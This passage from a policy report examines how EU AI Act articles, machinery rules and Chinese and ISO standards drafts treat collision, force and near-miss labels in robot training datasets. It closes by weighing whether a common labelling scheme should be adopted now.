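Article 10 of the AI Act applies more directly to the labels in a robot dataset, because it covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Providers must manage how the data is labelled and cleaned, look for gaps, and make the data as free of errors as possible for its purpose.

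Article 10 doesn't mention collisions or near-misses, though a regulator could argue that a dataset for household robots has a gap if it doesn't label collisions. If "success" refers only to the task, it isn't obviously an error to give that label to a run that toppled a salt shaker. The Article 10 duty falls on the company that provides the AI system, so a university that only publishes demonstrations wouldn't normally have it.

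Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act concern systems in operation. High-risk systems must automatically log events that help identify risks, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A near-miss could be one of those events, although the articles don't name it. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as those that cause death or serious harm to health or property, so it wouldn't cover a near-miss.

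These articles won't apply directly to robots that count as machinery, because the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) moved machinery out of the direct scope of the rules for high-risk systems. The Omnibus also postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

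The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's articles on data, logging and incident reports, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover an AI system only if it counts as high-risk, for instance because it is a safety component in a machine that needs outside assessment. A robot control policy that only moves cups might not qualify, though the definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

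Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers can die or suffer serious injury when AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP is more neutral and expects the effect to depend on what the Commission writes. The new requirements are probably the EU's best opportunity to specify that robots should log near-misses.

### Standards for robots and their data

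ISO 10218:2025 covers the design of industrial robots and the installations around them. Datasets are outside its scope. Its rules on separation and contact could supply limits for checking recordings, but they don't require anyone to label them.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's draft *Requirement for humanoid robot operation task dataset data format* (2025) lists 14 suggested fields for describing an episode, but only the timestamp and task description are mandatory. One optional field records success, failure or partial completion. Another can hold fault codes and alarms, and the sensor formats include contact force.

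An example in the draft's appendix comes fairly close to parts of the proposed record. In it, a robot hangs up clothes, and the file includes a peak force of 0.52 and a "human_distance" of 2.3, both without units. The distance applies to about 500 frames, and the file doesn't indicate whether it is the smallest distance or an average. The outcome is "success", with a score for how wrinkled the clothes are but no entry for collisions. The appendix is only informative, so publishers don't have to copy it.

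The association has also drafted a labelling standard, *Data Annotation for Humanoid Robot Datasets* (2025). According to its explanatory note, the standard is meant to reduce inconsistencies between annotators who interpret the same task differently. The note lists traceability among the qualities of a good label, which could support recording who assigned each label. The standard would be voluntary, and the note reports no trials.

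For household datasets, the Shanghai association (2025) proposes grading six properties, including safety and reliability, on a five-level scale. A buyer might use such a grade to compare datasets, but couldn't use it to find an episode in which a glass broke.

These documents are consultation drafts. *Shanghai releases humanoid robot dataset standard* (2025) reports that Shanghai officially released a set of dataset standards in September 2025, so the final fields may differ from the drafts. Even voluntary standards can influence what companies record, particularly if buyers start asking for certified data. Chinascope's *China Aims for Global Leadership with New Humanoid Robot Data Standards* reports that a national testing centre has issued China's first certification for humanoid robot datasets.

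An international standard, ISO 26264-1, is at an earlier stage. The project started on 9 January 2026, according to *Humanoid robot datasets*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO says the standard will cover datasets for humanoid robots from planning to decommissioning, including their quality, security and privacy.

Liu and colleagues' article is based on their work on this standard. They want manipulation datasets to preserve contact, force and recovery, and datasets about interaction with people to include proximity. They also say that near-miss analysis depends on accurate timing, but they don't propose a field for near-misses.

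| Rule | Records of a robot in operation | Labels on training data | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Software interventions and safety-related decisions | Not part of its recording duties | "Close calls", only for classifying machinery |
| AI Act | Event logs and serious incidents | General duties on data quality and labelling | Not named in the articles on data, logs or incidents |
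| ISO 10218:2025 | Mainly safe design and installation | Outside its scope | Not named in its scope |
| Shanghai format draft | Not its subject | Optional fields for outcome, faults and force | Not named |
| ISO 26264-1, in preparation | Not its subject | General requirements for datasets | Not named in its scope |

### Should everyone adopt one scheme now?

A common labeling scheme would let people combine datasets without guessing what each label means. Liu and colleagues point out that a failure label can depend on local knowledge that outsiders lack. This already causes problems, since a demonstration in which the robot drops a cup and recovers it can count as a success in one dataset and a failure in another. Severe accidents are probably also rare in any single collection of demonstrations, so researchers may need to pool several collections to study them.

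Teams are recording thousands of hours now, and if they wait to start measuring force, they can't recover the readings they missed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards are lagging behind the technology.

But a detailed scheme fixed today could easily include the wrong fields. Force limits still vary widely, and nobody appears to have measured how well near-misses predict collisions or how often two annotators mark the same event. If a standard made these fields compulsory, hurried annotators might enter "none" whenever they were unsure.

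The proposed record also has gaps. Kim and colleagues distinguish physical safety from procedural safety, which includes doing things in the right order. If a robot lifted an open jar and closed it afterwards without spilling anything, the record would contain no harmful event, even though the robot took an obvious risk.

Several organisations are also working on standards, which raises the risk of incompatible schemes. CGTN's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) describes a national system that covers the whole industry. *Technical requirements of embodied artificial intelligence teleoperation data collection systems* (2025), a proposal at the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, addresses the equipment used to record demonstrations.

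A sensible compromise would be to agree now on field names, units, timing and the use of "cannot tell", but let users set force limits and near-miss bands. Liu and colleagues similarly want each dataset's timing assumptions stated, but don't propose a universal threshold.

A small trial could then test the harder fields. Several teams could independently label the same 500 demonstrations and publish how long each field took and how often they agreed. Fields with poor agreement could stay optional until someone finds a better definition or a sensor that measures the event directly.
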